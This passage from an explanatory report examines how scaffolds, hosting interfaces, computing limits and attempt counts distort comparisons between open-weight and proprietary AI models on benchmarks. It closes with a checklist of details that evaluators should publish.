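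Even the interface through which a program reaches the model can affect its score. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports that scores on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on a coding benchmark from using its newer interface.

Hidden parallel attempts raise proprietary scores and hosting faults lower open-weight ones, so the gap looks wider than it is. An evaluator can reduce the error from hosting faults by first reproducing a score the developer has published, or by using the developer's own service. Epoch AI notes that developers' own services often have weaker data security, which is a drawback for anyone with secret exam questions.

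### Scaffold effects outside the olympiads

The olympiad studies rarely vary the model and the scaffold separately. Several studies in other fields do, but their results appear to conflict on which matters more.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific fields, such as identifying a molecule from its spectra. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, each in two scaffolds. They also measured each language model's reasoning ability with separate questions. In a statistical model of which runs succeeded, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

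Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found the opposite on τ-bench, where the scaffold accounted for more of the variance than the model did (2.9% versus 0.8%). They ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Changing only the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400. GPT-4o tied for first in one scaffold and came last in another.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team chose to test. With two models and two scaffolds, each factor's share of the variance grows with the square of the difference it makes. If the models average 40% and 80% and the scaffolds differ by five points, the model's share is 64 times the scaffold's. If the weaker model averaged 75% instead, the two shares would be equal, even though the scaffolds are the same. A figure such as 1.5% therefore applies only to the models and scaffolds tested. Ríos-García and colleagues tested two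 scaffolds, both simple loops in which a model calls tools and reads the results, so their study didn't measure what HOA's separate reviewer or GenCluster's tournament adds.

The τ-bench result is also uncertain, because it rests on 15 tasks and a single run of each combination. When the team repeated one combination with identical settings, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. That change of 0.133 is half the largest scaffold effect and at least as large as many of the other differences between scaffolds. The team presents its figures as estimates, and no individual scaffold effect was statistically significant.

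#### Larger gains from weaker baselines

*DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that calculate the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. It compared a simple loop with four tools against a scaffold with specialised tools, stored expertise and a verifier. The scaffold helped mainly where the simple loop did badly. On the hardest group of tasks, calculating how a crystal resists deformation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 0.18 to 0.40 with the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 0.62 to 0.59, a drop that could be due to chance.

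DeepSeek's starting score was low because the program it wrote used the wrong sign for stress, which gave answers with correct magnitudes but reversed signs. The scaffold's fixed procedure may have prevented this error, although the team did not test the scaffold's parts separately. Claude did not make the error, so preventing it could not raise Claude's score.

In the same study, DeepSeek and Claude performed about equally on 100 fixed tasks, with or without the scaffold. Both scored 0.88 with it. With the simple loop, Claude scored about 0.78, a figure that comes from older runs and takes the best of several attempts at some tasks. DeepSeek's baseline from the same older runs was 0.79. DeepSeek also has a simple-loop score of 0.71, but comparing that with Claude's 0.78 would wrongly suggest that the scaffold closed a gap between the models. Comparing DeepSeek's 0.88 with Claude's 0.78 would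 also mislead, because the open-weight model's ten-point lead would come entirely from the scaffold.

#### A scaffold tuned on one exam and tested on three others

PhysicsMinions and Huang's Gemini agent both owe some of their scores to tuning on the exams used to evaluate them. Du and colleagues tested how well such tuning carries over to other exams. They asked several models to improve a scaffold for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, using the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Each model could change the prompts, checks and voting rules, with at most ten calls per problem. The team then froze the scaffold and ran it on the 2023, 2024 and 2026 exams.

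| Scaffold | AIME 2025, used for tuning | Average of the other three years | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 21.1% | 20.0% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote of five answers | 24.4% | 24.8% | 5.0 |
| Designed by MLExpert before its final training stage | 37.8% | 38.1% | 3.5 |
| Designed by Kimi K3 | 45.6% | 40.0% | 8.7 |
| Designed by MLExpert | 46.7% | 43.7% | 8.4 |
| Designed by GLM-5.3 | 47.8% | 48.1% | 9.4 |

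Most of the gains carried over to exams the scaffolds were not tuned on. GLM-5.3's scaffold raised accuracy by 27 points on the exam used for tuning and 28 points on the others, while Kimi K3's raised it by 24 and 20 points. These results are encouraging for olympiad scaffolds, but AIME papers closely resemble each other and every answer is a whole number. A physics scaffold tuned to one paper's graphs might not transfer as well.

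The last column shows that a scaffold's design matters as well as the amount of computation. The scaffold with 3.5 calls scored 13 points higher than a majority vote with five calls. It also came within two points of Kimi K3's scaffold, which used more than twice as many calls. Calls are only a rough measure of computation, since one call may be much longer than another.

#### Memory and processors

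When an agent runs code, its score can depend on the computer as well as the harness. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve by running commands. The company kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks fixed and changed only the computing resources. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no resource limits than with the strictest ones. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

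Increasing resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes and had little effect on the score. Beyond that, agents could use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software packages. A generous limit therefore favours models that rely on heavy tools, while models that write lean code benefit from a strict one. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched the setups. For olympiads, this applies mostly to agents that write and test programs, since a model answering a physics question without tools runs no code.

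### How many months behind

Many estimates of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models are given in months, based on when a proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged proprietary ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

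Estimates of the lag between open-weight and proprietary models tend to be longer for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One of AISI's two methods used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security. The Decoder reports that on these tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the proprietary Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

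Each estimate depends on the harness used to produce its scores. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, usually several times, with the same documented settings for every model. It takes scores for other benchmarks from outside leaderboards whose methods it knows less well. Settings can greatly affect scores even when a model runs without a scaffold. Anthropic announced 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs.

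A small change in the harness can noticeably change these estimates. The four-month lag that Epoch AI estimates corresponds to eight points on its index, or about two points a month. If faulty hosting lowered the open-weight models' scores by two points, the true lag would be three months. A scaffold that added four points to only the open-weight models' scores would halve the measured lag without narrowing the gap between the models themselves.

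None of these figures measures olympiad performance, but they suggest that a bare open-weight model will usually match an older proprietary model rather than the newest one. When an announcement reports that an open-weight system has fully caught up, readers should check whether both systems had the same scaffold.

### What a comparison should report

For both sides of a comparison, evaluators should publish at least the following facts.

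| Fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, reasoning effort and test date | GPT-5.2 gained 9.6 points on FrontierScience-Olympiad from effort alone |
| Hosting company, interface and token limit | The same weights can score differently on different services |
| Scaffold, tools, web access and reference material | HOA's chemistry wiki may explain part of its gain |
| Number of attempts and the rule for choosing one | A best-of-32 score is not comparable with an average |
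| Treatment of errors, timeouts and empty answers | A retry and a zero can lead to different rankings |
| Calls, tokens, cost and running time per problem | Without them, nobody can compare systems at equal cost |
| Memory and processor limits, if the agent runs code | They moved one coding score by six points |
| Exam parts, maximum marks and form of the figures | Their absence makes DeepSeek's chemistry scores hard to compare |
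| Grader, marking scheme and source of the medal line | The same physics score can be gold or silver |
| Results for every question in every run | Readers need them to calculate the error in a difference |

Evaluators can't give full details of how a proprietary product produced an answer if it may work in parallel, so they should record the number of attempts as unknown rather than as one.

Results for every run also show when a system is unreliable, which an average can hide. In Zhang, Motaali and colleagues' test with the trade records, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored zero and Claude's worst scored 0.787.

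If a team can run only one more experiment, testing the proprietary model in the open-weight model's scaffold is usually the most useful. The P1 team published no such run for GPT-5.2.
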